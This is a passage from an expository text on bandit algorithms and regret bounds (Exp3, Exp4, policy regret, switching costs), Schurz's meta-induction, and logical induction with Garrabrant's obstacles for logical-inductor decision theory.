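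Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a version that doesn't need this term. It uses losses (1 minus the reward) and lowers an option's weight in proportion to its estimated loss. An option the learner doesn't take has an estimated loss of 0, so its share of the total weight tends to recover while the learner takes other options.

### How much regret is unavoidable

Auer and colleagues prove that the expected regret of Exp3 is at most

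(e − 1)γT + (K ln K)/γ.

The proof tracks the total weight W, which can grow quickly only if the learner receives a lot of reward. W is also at least as large as the weight of any single option, which grows exponentially with that option's estimated total reward. So if any option has a high total, the learner must have received nearly as much. A larger γ raises the first term of the regret bound, because the learner explores more, and lowers the second, because it adjusts its weights faster.

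The best compromise gives a bound of about 2.63√(TK ln K), which is about 310 for two options and 10,000 rounds. The version that works with losses lowers the bound to √(2TK ln K), about 167, or 0.017 per round. Since the bound grows with the square root of T, halving the bound per round takes four times as many rounds. A learner that doesn't know T in advance can still achieve a bound of 2√(TK ln K), about 235, if it slows its adjustments at the right rate.

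These bounds are on expected regret, and regret in a single run may be much higher. Auer and colleagues calculate that Exp3's erratic estimates could push its regret to the order of T^(3/4). Their variant Exp3.P adds a bonus to each estimate, with larger bonuses for options it is less likely to choose, and keeps regret to the order of √(KT ln(KT/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Exp3.P is Hannan consistent if it is restarted for successive runs, each twice as long as the last.

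No algorithm can do much better. Auer and colleagues show that if T is at least K, every learner has an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20 for some rewards. Suppose each option pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, except for one whose chance of paying 1 is higher by about √(K/T). The learner can try each option only about T/K times on average, which is too few to detect so small an advantage. It therefore picks a worse option in a large share of the T rounds and loses about √(K/T) each time, for a total regret on the order of √(KT).

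For two options and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is only 7, so the constants leave a wide gap between the two bounds. As functions of K and T, the bounds differ only by a factor of √(ln K), and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that an algorithm published in 2009 removes that factor.

### Learning from experts

A fixed option is a poor benchmark when the problem changes from round to round. For example, in the digit bets with an alternating sure amount, a rule that switches options at the right times earns more than always choosing either one. A learner can compete with such a rule by treating it as an "expert", which recommends an option (or a probability for each option) in each round but comes with no promised reward.

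With N experts, the learner could run Exp3 on the experts as if they were the options. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound √(2TN ln N) is about 11,750. This bound is useless because the best expert cannot earn more than 10,000.

Exp4, also from Auer and colleagues, uses each reward to learn about every expert that recommended the chosen option. It keeps a weight for each expert and chooses an option with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by the experts that recommend it, apart from a little extra exploration. It then divides the reward by that probability, as Exp3 does, and credits the result to each of those experts.

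In the digit bets, let the three experts be "always the digit", "always the sure amount" and "the sure amount if it is above 0.5, otherwise the digit", with equal starting weights. If the sure amount is 0.6, two of the three recommend it, so without extra exploration the learner takes it with probability 2/3. If it does, the estimated reward is 0.6/(2/3) = 0.9, and the learner credits this to both experts that recommended the sure amount.

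When Exp4 uses losses and no extra exploration, its expected regret over T rounds, with K options and N experts, is at most √(2TK ln N). With two options, 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 526, or 0.053 per round. With a million experts, it is only about 743. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of experts, so a learner can compete with a very large class of rules without needing many more rounds.

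The exact rate was an open question until recently. Kale's *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* (2013) improved the upper bound to order √(TK ln(N/K)). When *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) appeared, the best known lower bound was of order √(TK ln N/ln K). The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives this lower bound by splitting the T rounds equally among m = ln N/ln K separate bandit problems, with one expert for every combination of answers. Each problem lasts T/m rounds, so the learner has regret of order √(KT/m) on each and √(mKT) in total.

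Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues raised the lower bound to match Kale's upper bound, but only for learners with restricted feedback. For ordinary learners, they added an upper bound that depends on how much the experts agree. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) then proved the matching lower bound without the restriction in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, so the best possible regret is of order √(TK ln(N/K)).

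The proof arranges the options in about K/2 pairs and divides the experts among the pairs. In each round, one option in each pair pays. Every expert picks the paying option in its pair half of the time, except for one expert whose chance is higher by ε. The learner can't use results from one pair to judge the experts in another, so it has to search the pairs one by one. Searching a pair takes on the order of ln(N/K)/ε² rounds, because each pair has about 2N/K experts to tell apart. If ε is about √(K ln(N/K)/T), the search takes up all T rounds, and the learner loses on the order of εT.

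The advice in this proof depends on the learner's earlier choices. Chase and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds when advice and rewards are fixed in advance. Replacing ln N with ln(N/K) matters little for two options and 1,000 experts, since the first is 6.9 and the second is 6.2. With 500 options and 1,000 experts, ln(N/K) is only 0.7, and the order of the regret falls by a factor of about three.

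### The price in computing time

A learner can have low regret and still need an impractical amount of computation. In every round, Exp4 must get advice from every expert and update every weight, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of experts, N. Suppose the experts are the roughly 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. With two options and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 1,665, or 0.17 per round, which a learner could tolerate. But no computer could run all those programs even once.

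Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, study whether a learner can reach low regret faster with an "optimisation oracle", a subroutine that finds the best expert for any mixture of past rounds in a single step. The learner also sees how every expert would have done. Without the oracle, standard methods for N experts need total time of order N/ε² to bring average regret down to ε. With it, Hazan and Koren's algorithm needs about √N/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, and √N is still 10¹⁵ when there are 10³⁰ experts.

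They also prove that no algorithm can improve on √N in general, even with this oracle. In ordinary statistical learning, where the examples come independently from one fixed distribution, a learner with the same oracle needs time of only order ln N. The √N limit applies to experts with no known structure. If the experts are, say, the paths through a network, and the loss of a path is the sum of the losses on its links, the learner can exploit that structure and often needs time only polynomial in ln N. But a class such as "all programs of a given length" has no such structure.

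### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used results of this kind to answer David Hume's problem of induction. Inductive methods, which project past patterns into the future, have worked well so far. But concluding that they will keep working is itself an induction, so the argument seems to assume what it should prove. Hans Reichenbach replied in the 1930s that if any method can find stable frequencies in nature, induction can. However, some other method, such as consulting a clairvoyant, might still predict individual events better.

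Schurz applies induction to prediction methods, first in a 2008 paper and at length in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). In each round, several methods predict a number between 0 and 1. A "meta-inductivist" sees their predictions and past scores, and predicts a weighted average. Only methods that have outscored the meta-inductivist so far get weight, and those with a larger lead get more. With m methods and n rounds, the meta-inductivist's average score is at most √(m/n) below that of the best method. For ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the gap is at most 0.1. If one of the methods is a clairvoyant's and it predicts better than the others, the meta-inductivist ends up following it.

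This learner can be deterministic because it can average the methods' predictions. Under the scoring rules Schurz considers, the average prediction scores at least as well as the methods do on average. An agent choosing between two boxes cannot average them, so it has to randomise.

The argument has two steps. First, the theorem shows that meta-induction is optimal in the long run among all accessible methods, meaning those whose predictions and scores the meta-inductivist can observe. The theorem holds for every possible sequence of events, so this step assumes nothing about whether the future resembles the past. Second, ordinary inductive methods have so far been more successful than their rivals, so the meta-inductivist should favour them now. Schurz holds that this is not circular, because the theorem justifies relying on past scores without a further induction.

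One objection is that an optimal method can still be useless, since the meta-inductivist may predict badly if every accessible method does. Schurz accepts this. He claims only that no accessible method does better than meta-induction in the long run, which is a reason to use it whether or not prediction is possible. This conclusion is weaker than most people want from a justification of induction, but that is why Schurz can argue for it without assumptions about nature.

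Another objection is that the optimality result does not extend to infinitely many methods, as Eckhart Arnold pointed out in 2010. Schurz answers that finite beings only ever have finitely many methods available. Tom Sterkenburg replied in 2019 that people keep inventing new ones, so the argument needs a form of optimality that covers a growing pool. Exponential weights help because, with N methods over T rounds, their average regret is of order √(ln N/T) when the learner sees every method's score. This average can still tend to zero if the pool grows slowly enough and each method is judged from the round in which it joins.

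David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem says that every method of prediction has the same expected success when averaged evenly over all possible sequences of events. This seems to contradict Schurz. He replied in 2017 that such an average treats every continuation of the past as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that the past is no guide to the future. Also, two methods can have equal averages even if, in the long run, one beats the other on some sequences and never loses to it on any, provided the sequences on which they differ have a combined probability of zero.

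The optimality theorem covers how well predictions succeed but not the computing resources needed to make them. When an agent has to run the methods itself, a method is accessible only if the agent has enough resources to run it alongside all the others.

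## Is low regret the right goal when the environment reacts to the learner?

A shop that raises its prices today may have fewer customers tomorrow, whatever it charges then. In cases like this, the reward in a round depends on earlier choices as well as the present one. Learners such as Exp3, which picks options at random and favours those with high estimated rewards, still have low regret here, but they may earn very little reward.

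### What ordinary regret compares

Let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the reward in round t after the choices x₁, …, x_t, and let X₁, …, X_T be the choices the learner actually makes. Its ordinary regret is

R(T) = max over y of E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_(t−1), y) − Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)].

The two sums differ only in the last choice of each round. The benchmark is therefore the total for a learner that secretly took option y every time, while the environment reacted as if it had taken X₁, X₂ and so on. Arora and colleagues point out that no learner could be in this position, so it is unclear why anyone should want to match that total.

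A learner can lower this kind of regret by earning more or by lowering the benchmark. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a particular option, every option pays nothing in the next round. A learner that always takes this option gets nothing from round 2 onwards. Given that history, every other option would also have paid nothing in those rounds, so the learner's regret stops growing after the first round. If another option would have paid 1 in every round had the learner taken it from the start, the learner has missed nearly all the reward it could have earned but has almost no regret. Arora and colleagues use a similar example to show that an algorithm can reduce its regret just by making the alternatives it is compared with perform worse.

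### Policy regret

Their alternative, policy regret, compares the learner with what the environment would have paid if the learner had taken the other option from the start:

P(T) = max over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y) − E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)].

The two measures are equal when the environment doesn't react to the learner's past choices. When it does, policy regret is more meaningful, but no learner can keep policy regret low in every environment.

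To prove this, suppose there are two options, and let y be one that the learner takes first with probability p of at least 1/2. The environment gives a reward of 1 in round 1. In every later round, it gives 0 if the learner's first choice was y and 1 otherwise. Always taking the other option would give a total reward of T, and the learner gets p(T − 1) less than that on average. Its policy regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/2, or about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero because both options give the same reward in any given round.

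Randomising doesn't solve the problem, since the environment can be designed around the learner's most likely first choice. With K options, the same argument gives a policy regret of at least (T − 1)/K, which still grows in proportion to T. Irreversible mistakes cause similar trouble in stochastic environments.

Exp3 can also do badly in an environment where no single mistake has permanent consequences. Arora and colleagues describe an environment that runs its own copy of Exp3 on the learner's past choices and sets each option's loss to the probability that the copy now gives it. If the learner uses Exp3 and there are two options, its probabilities settle near 1/2, so it loses about half a point per round. If the learner took the same option every time, the copy would learn to avoid that option, and the learner's average loss would tend to zero.

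### Environments with a short memory

Low policy regret is possible if the reward depends only on the present choice and the m choices before it. Arora and colleagues show that almost any learner with low ordinary regret can then be adapted to achieve low policy regret by having it choose less often. Their method, called mini-batching, divides the rounds into batches of length τ, with τ greater than m. If the learner uses Exp3, for example, Exp3 selects an option at the start of each batch, and the learner takes that option until the batch ends. Exp3 is then updated with the average reward, as if the whole batch were a single round.

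After the first m rounds of a batch, the environment remembers only the option that the learner is taking now. From then on it pays exactly what it would have paid if the learner had taken that option from the start. The benchmarks for ordinary and policy regret can therefore differ by at most m points per batch. There are about T/τ batches, so the difference is at most mT/τ in total. If Exp3's regret over J rounds is at most C√J, its regret over the batches is at most C√(T/τ) in batch averages, which is τ times as much in points. Allowing up to τ points for an incomplete batch at the end, the policy regret is at most

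C√(Tτ) + mT/τ + τ.

Longer batches decrease the second term but increase the first, because Exp3 makes fewer updates. The two terms balance when τ is of order T^(1/3), and both are then of order T^(2/3). For Exp3 with K options, Arora and colleagues obtain a bound of (m + 1)(7K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), plus terms that grow more slowly.

With two options, a million rounds and a memory of one round, the batches are 47 rounds long and the bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. With a memory of ten rounds, the bound rises to about 235,000, which is a weak guarantee. The learner can use this method without knowing m, but if it knows that m is 10, it can lengthen its batches to about 218 rounds, which lowers the bound to about 92,000.

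### Why bandit feedback makes this harder

The rate T^(2/3) is worse than the √T that Exp3 achieves for ordinary regret, and Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method existed. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) showed in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that no method can improve this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. They studied a learner that incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes option. This environment is one of the simplest with a memory, since its losses depend on only one past choice, the previous one.

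In their construction, all the options give the same drifting reward, except for one that always gives ε more. A learner that stays with one option sees the drift but cannot tell whether it has the better option. It can find out only by switching and comparing the rewards before and after. Each comparison is noisy, so the learner needs about 1/ε² switches to find the better option, and it loses about 1/ε² points by making them. If it doesn't find that option, it loses about εT points. With ε = T^(−1/3), both losses are of order T^(2/3).

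If the drift were independent noise in each round, the learner could take each option for a long time and average the rewards, switching only K − 1 times. If each round's amount were the previous round's plus fresh noise, the rewards would wander outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues instead add fresh noise to the amount from a particular earlier round. To find that round, they write the current round number in binary and change its last 1 to a 0, so round 180 (10110100) builds on round 176 (10110000). Each amount then contains at most about log₂ T noise terms, which limits how far the rewards wander, and the learner finds out little from any single switch.

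The resulting lower bound is K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/(100 log₂ T). For two options and a million rounds this is only about 6, so it constrains regret little at practical horizons. It exceeds the lower bound of √(KT)/20 for ordinary regret only after about 400 trillion rounds. The bound matters because it grows faster than √T. A learner that sees the rewards of all the options can keep its regret to order √T even with the switching fee, so bandit feedback makes this problem harder even over arbitrarily many rounds.

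Gan (2026) closed the remaining gap in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*. For many rounds, the best possible regret with the fee is of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/log^(2/3)(2 + T/K), so taking one option throughout each batch leads to slightly more regret than necessary. Gan's learner switches at random times within a batch and gives more weight to rewards close to a switch, where drift has had less time to obscure the difference between the options. The method assumes that past choices matter only through the fee, so it does not improve the upper bound for every environment with a short memory.

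Another approach restricts how strongly the environment reacts instead of how long it remembers. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory, provided that the total effect of past choices is at most of order √T. This condition excludes the environment that punishes a first move forever, because the total effect there is T − 1. It can also exclude switching fees, which add up to more than order √T if the learner switches often enough.

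### When the two kinds of regret conflict

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that in some environments no learner can have both low policy regret and low ordinary regret. Low policy regret therefore doesn't guarantee low ordinary regret, even though policy regret looks like a stricter version of it.

In one version of their example, there are two options, 0 and 1, and the reward depends on the last three choices. The sequence 1, 1, 1 gives a reward of 1/2, the sequence 1, 1, 0 gives 1, and any other sequence gives nothing. Always taking option 1 earns 1/2 per round. Taking option 0 after two 1s earns 1, but the next two rounds give nothing. Each 0 lowers the learner's total reward by at least half a point compared with always taking 1.

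A learner with low policy regret must therefore take option 0 very rarely. In almost every round, its last two choices were then both 1, and with that history, taking 0 would have earned 1 instead of 1/2. Its ordinary regret is therefore close to T/2. A learner that repeats 1, 1, 0 earns 1/3 per round and has no ordinary regret, because always taking the same option would not have earned more with the history held fixed. But if it had actually taken 1 in every round, the history would have been different and it would have earned 1/2 per round, so its policy regret is about T/6.

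This environment exists only to produce the conflict. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that an opponent pursuing its own interests is a more realistic case. They prove that if both players in a repeated game use learning rules that have low ordinary regret and change their probabilities slowly, as Exp3 does, both also have low policy regret. This is because a slow learner hardly reacts to its opponent's last few moves. However, they measure policy regret by changing only the last m moves, and m must stay small, so the measure leaves out what a player could have gained by teaching the opponent to behave differently over a long period.

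Such gains can be large. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives each player 0.2 and mutual cooperation gives each 0.6. Two players with low ordinary regret end up defecting. Two players who use tit for tat cooperate and get three times as much, yet their ordinary regret grows in proportion to T, because defecting in every round would have earned more if the other player had still cooperated.

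Liu and colleagues propose a measure, repeated policy regret, under which two tit-for-tat players do well. It compares the player with alternative strategies that may react to past moves and change over time, and it accounts for how the opponents would react to each alternative. A player can keep this regret low only if the alternative strategies change slowly and neither they nor the opponents have perfect memories.

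A learner may be unable to recover from a mistake even when its opponent remembers only one round. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. After a single defection it defects for ever, because its own defection in each round makes it defect in the next. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of earlier moves fades exponentially. They give an efficient algorithm for the case where the opponents also change their strategies slowly. Without that condition, their method for minimising the full measure needs a subroutine that solves hard optimisation problems.

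### A problem where less regret means less reward

The conflict can arise within a single round if the environment predicts the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the rewards depend on p, the probability that the agent takes option a₁. Option a₁ pays 1/4 + p/2, and option a₂ always pays p/4 more than that. The agent's expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4,

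which increases with p over the whole range from 0 to 1. Its regret is the reward of a₂ minus this amount, which comes to p²/4 and also increases with p.

| Probability of a₁ | a₁ pays | a₂ pays | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

To minimise regret, the agent must always take a₂, which gives it the lowest reward it can get. Over many rounds, a learner whose average regret tends to zero must take a₁ less and less often, so its average reward falls towards 0.25. Measuring regret as a ratio instead of a difference leads to the same choice, because the better option's reward is 4/3 of the agent's when p = 1 and equal to it when p = 0.

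In a second variant, both options give a reward of 1/4 + p/2. Every learner then has zero regret, even one that always takes a₂ and gets 0.25 when it could have had 0.75.

Someone who defends low regret as a goal could reply that a₂ gives at least as much reward as a₁ whatever the environment has predicted. This is the familiar argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that decision theorists disagree about it. They object that a standard for agents that learn from rewards should not require an agent to get as little reward as possible.

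Policy regret favours a₁ in both variants, because an agent that always took a₁ would get 0.75 and one that always took a₂ would get 0.25. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses a definition that explicitly covers such cases. The opponent reacts to the learner's last m policies, including the present one, and the benchmark is the best fixed policy, given the reaction that policy would cause. But this definition works only against opponents with limited memory. It also requires definite rewards for histories that never happened, a requirement Oesterheld and colleagues want to avoid.

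### Should a rational agent have to randomise?

The main argument for low regret as a standard is that nearly every program can achieve it by randomising. Oesterheld and colleagues grant this, but they find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on the exceptions currently being rare or unimportant.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, choosing by coin toss removes the agent's regret but doesn't raise its reward above the 1/2 it could get by always taking the sure option. If the environment can foresee the toss, the agent gets nothing whenever it takes the other option, and its average reward falls to 1/4.

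In other problems, randomising helps. If the environment rewards only the option it predicts the agent will not take, a predictable agent gets nothing, while one that decides by a coin toss the environment cannot predict gets 1/2 on average. An agent that never randomises can get 0 in every round of this problem and still satisfy the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues. This is a disadvantage of their position whenever an agent has a reliable source of randomness.

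Randomness also helps an agent compare rules fairly. Suppose that in each round the agent picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. One rule picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest number if none is above 1/2. If the agent tests the first rule mainly on lists of small numbers and the second mainly on lists with larger ones, the worse rule may have the higher average. Oesterheld and colleagues note that every deterministic schedule of tests is biased in this way for some sequence of problems. Assigning the tests at random removes the bias, as it does in a medical trial. Their own solution is for each rule to include a promised reward, so that the agent can judge the rule by whether it earns that reward, even if the agent tests different rules on different problems.

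## Can a bounded reasoner's probabilities tell it what to do?

If an agent had sensible probabilities for the facts it has not had time to work out, it could follow ordinary decision theory and take the option with the highest expected utility. It would not need to compare the track records of options or rules. A program can compute such probabilities, and they work well for remote digits of π. But they can be badly wrong about options the agent never takes, and the known fix causes problems when rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice.

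### Probabilities as prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a sentence a probability of 0.4 must buy or sell shares in it at 40 cents.

The reasoner sets new prices every day. A "deductive process", such as a program that searches for proofs, publishes a growing list of theorems. By day n it might have published every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to set good prices for sentences before their proofs or refutations arrive.

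Traders bet against the reasoner. A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. Its running time can grow at most polynomially with the day number n, for example as n² or n³. Unlike the experts in Exp4, traders don't need an opinion about what is true. If a sentence and its double negation have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one without knowing what either means.

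Only an omniscient reasoner could avoid every Dutch book, so Garrabrant and colleagues use a weaker test. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The possible gains and losses on each day are the values of the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published so far true. Some of these assignments contradict theorems that nobody has proved yet, so applying the test does not require omniscience.

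Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. Every share is then certain to be worth $1, and the trader gains another 50 cents each day forever, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. If it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, it spends $5. Once the deductive process proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if no one ever finds out which one is true.

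A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A market can meet this definition even if its prices are bad on any finite number of days. For example, it could set every price to zero on day 23 and still qualify, as long as its prices on the other days were sound.

The definition nevertheless has many consequences. Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that people have wanted from reasoning about unproved claims. They designed logical inductors only to be computable and hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten properties follow. For instance, the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy one share low and sell it high, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability. And if an efficient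 program generates a list of theorems, the price of the n-th theorem on day n tends to $1, even if its proof is far too long for anyone to have found by then.

### How to compute the prices

The trades depend on the prices and the prices must take account of the trades, so it could be impossible to set any price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring that orders change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between.

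Their algorithm has four steps.

1. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. Each pair is a trader, which places no orders if its program overruns the limit. On day n the algorithm uses the first n traders.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each copy's orders so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget.
3. It multiplies the orders of the k-th trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and adds all the orders together to form one large trader, the "trading firm".
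4. It searches for prices at which the firm's orders for that day would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

To see why such prices exist, suppose we raise the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade in a sentence, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, none of which can make it money. For example, if the firm orders 10 × (0.6 − price) shares of a sentence, the price that stays the same is 60 cents. If it orders one share at any price, the price that stays the same is $1. The algorithm finds prices close enough to a fixed point by trying one set of fractions after another.

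The firm's gains over all days add up to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. With the weights in step 3, all the copies together can lose at most $2. If some trader could exploit the market, its copy with a large enough budget would eventually gain enough to cover those losses and push the firm's total above $1. Since that can't happen, no efficient trader exploits the market.

### Remote digits of π

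Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too long to write out. The n-th sentence says that the digit at the n-th position is a 7. Each sentence is easy to write down but would take a very long time to check.

They call a list of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences tends to p, both in the whole list and in every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make from it using the market's prices. They prove that, for such a list, the price of the n-th sentence on day n tends to p. So if the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the inductor learns to give each of these sentences a probability of about 10% until it gets the answer.

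The argument again involves a trader. Suppose the price of "this binary digit is a 1" keeps dropping to 30 cents even though half of the digits are 1s, including when the price is low. A trader that buys at that price gains 20 cents per share on average. It limits its risk by waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones.

This gives an agent the estimate it lacked when choosing between a remote binary digit and a sure 0.6. An inductor's expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the average of its prices for the sentences "the quantity exceeds i/n", with i running from 0 to n − 1. For a binary digit, these sentences are all true if the digit is 1 and all false if it is 0, so the expectation tends to the probability of a 1, which is 0.5. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore learns to take the 0.6.

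The digits must be unpredictable even for a reasoner with as much computing time as the inductor, because traders can learn whatever the inductor has worked out by reading its prices. The inductor needs far more time than its traders, so the 2^t-th digits in the repeated version of the bet may not be far enough out to be unpredictable for such a reasoner.

Prices can also be good despite a long run of errors. Garrabrant and colleagues arrange sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on. For each block, a single remote digit determines whether the sentences are all true or all false. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences priced at 50 cents so far have been true. The inductor still learns to price these sentences at about 50 cents.

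### No timetable for learning

Exp3's regret bound gives a figure for any number of rounds, but logical induction has no comparable bound. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a deadline after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence was provable. Anyone could then determine whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin and a day past its deadline on which the price is outside that margin. One search must succeed, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can calculate those deadlines.

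This rules out a general timetable, though not one for some narrower class of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how an inductor's speed of convergence trades off against its running time. They call their own algorithm's running time abysmal and do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but methods now common in machine learning share its basic idea of combining many experts and rewarding the accurate ones.

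The algorithm also can't prioritize the sentences that matter for a decision, so an agent that must choose by tomorrow can't direct it to work on the sentences about that choice first.

### The agent that takes five dollars for ever

The obvious way to build an agent on an inductor is to have it choose the option with the highest conditional expected utility. Let A be the agent's choice on day n and U its utility. The agent calculates E(U | A = a) for each option a from that day's prices. The conditional probability of one sentence given another is the price of their conjunction divided by the price of the second.

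*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) tests this agent on the choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. Utility is U = A/10, so taking the five gives 0.5 and taking the ten gives 1. In *Embedded Agency*, certainty about the choice led to a division by zero. An inductor's probability for "A = 10" can be tiny without being zero, so the agent can do the division, but the result may be meaningless.

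The problem comes from bets that are void if a condition fails, which a trader can build from ordinary shares. Suppose "A = 10" costs 2 cents and "A = 10 and U = 1" costs 1 cent, so the probability of U = 1 given A = 10 is 0.5. A trader can push this probability down by selling two shares of the second sentence and buying one of the first, at no net cost. If the agent takes 5, all these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. The trader loses money only if the agent takes 10 and gets a utility of 1.

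Garrabrant gives most of the market's initial wealth to one trader that makes such bets on a large scale. These bets force the expected utility of taking 10 down to about 0, while the same trader's bets on taking 5 keep its expected utility near the correct value of 0.5. The agent therefore takes 5, which voids the bets about 10. The trader keeps all its money and can make the same bets the next day, so the agent takes 5 forever.

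This market is still a logical inductor, because the criterion corrects errors only if a trader can profit from them. A trader that knew the true value of taking 10 could bet against the rich trader, but its bets would be void too, so it would gain nothing. The case-based learner that settled for 0.4 and never tried the option paying 0.7 was stuck for much the same reason. That learner had no information about the other option, whereas here the agent's own definition of utility implies that 10 is worth more.

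Garrabrant and colleagues noted a gap of this kind in 2016. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but after the proof, everything follows from that assumption because it is a contradiction. A deterministic agent has a similar problem when it considers what would happen if it took an option that its program will not take. Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee that an inductor's answers to such questions would be reasonable.

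The example shows that the criterion allows an inductor to fail, not that a typical one would. In a discussion below Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat explained that inductors' behaviour is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often resort to worst cases such as a hostile trader with a fortune. Another reader had suggested adding rich traders to keep the probability of every option above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this would not bankrupt the hostile trader. Whatever probability the market assigns to the agent taking 10, the trader's bets about 10 can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes it.

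### Forcing the agent to explore

The agent can follow a different rule to make sure that those bets are sometimes settled. It picks a small number ε, takes 5 if the price of "A = 5" is below ε, and takes 10 if the price of "A = 10" is below ε. Otherwise it compares expected utilities as before.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent would normally take 5. If the price of "A = 10" stayed below 1 cent, the agent would take 10 every day, and traders would profit by buying. If the price stayed well above 1 cent, the agent would never take 10, and traders would profit by selling. The price therefore settles very close to 1 cent, and the agent takes 10 on about one day in a hundred, but traders can't efficiently tell which days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that if a sentence is true exactly when its price is below p, then its price tends to p.

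The rich trader now loses money whenever the agent explores and eventually can no longer control the price. Garrabrant states that the agent learns to take 10 except when it explores, so in the long run the share of days on which it takes 5 keeps returning to ε or less.

An agent that explores with ε = 0.01 and faces 10,000 decisions will deliberately choose badly about 100 times, and one bad choice may be disastrous. Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. The agent can now take an option either because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it, and the consequences may depend on the reason, especially if someone is trying to predict the agent.

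### When exploration gives the wrong lesson

Garrabrant shows this by changing the utility to

U = (A + 100 · P(A = 5))/1000,

where P(A = 5) is the inductor's own probability, on that day, that the agent will take 5. The agent gains a little by taking 10 but much more by being expected to take 5. This is essentially Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent.

With ε = 0.01, the probability of taking 5 is about 0.01 if the agent normally takes 10, and about 0.99 if it normally takes 5. The utilities are then as follows.

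| Usual choice | P(A = 5) | Utility of taking 5 | Utility of taking 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |

Whichever option the agent usually takes, it finds that 10 pays 0.005 more. The inductor can't predict which days the agent will explore, so its probability that the agent takes 5 is practically the same on those days as on others. An agent that usually takes 5 finds that 10 pays better on the rare days it takes it, so it switches. The inductor's probability that the agent takes 5 then falls, which lowers the utility of both options. The agent ends up earning about 0.01 per day, although it would earn (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105 if it always took 5 and the inductor had learned to expect this.

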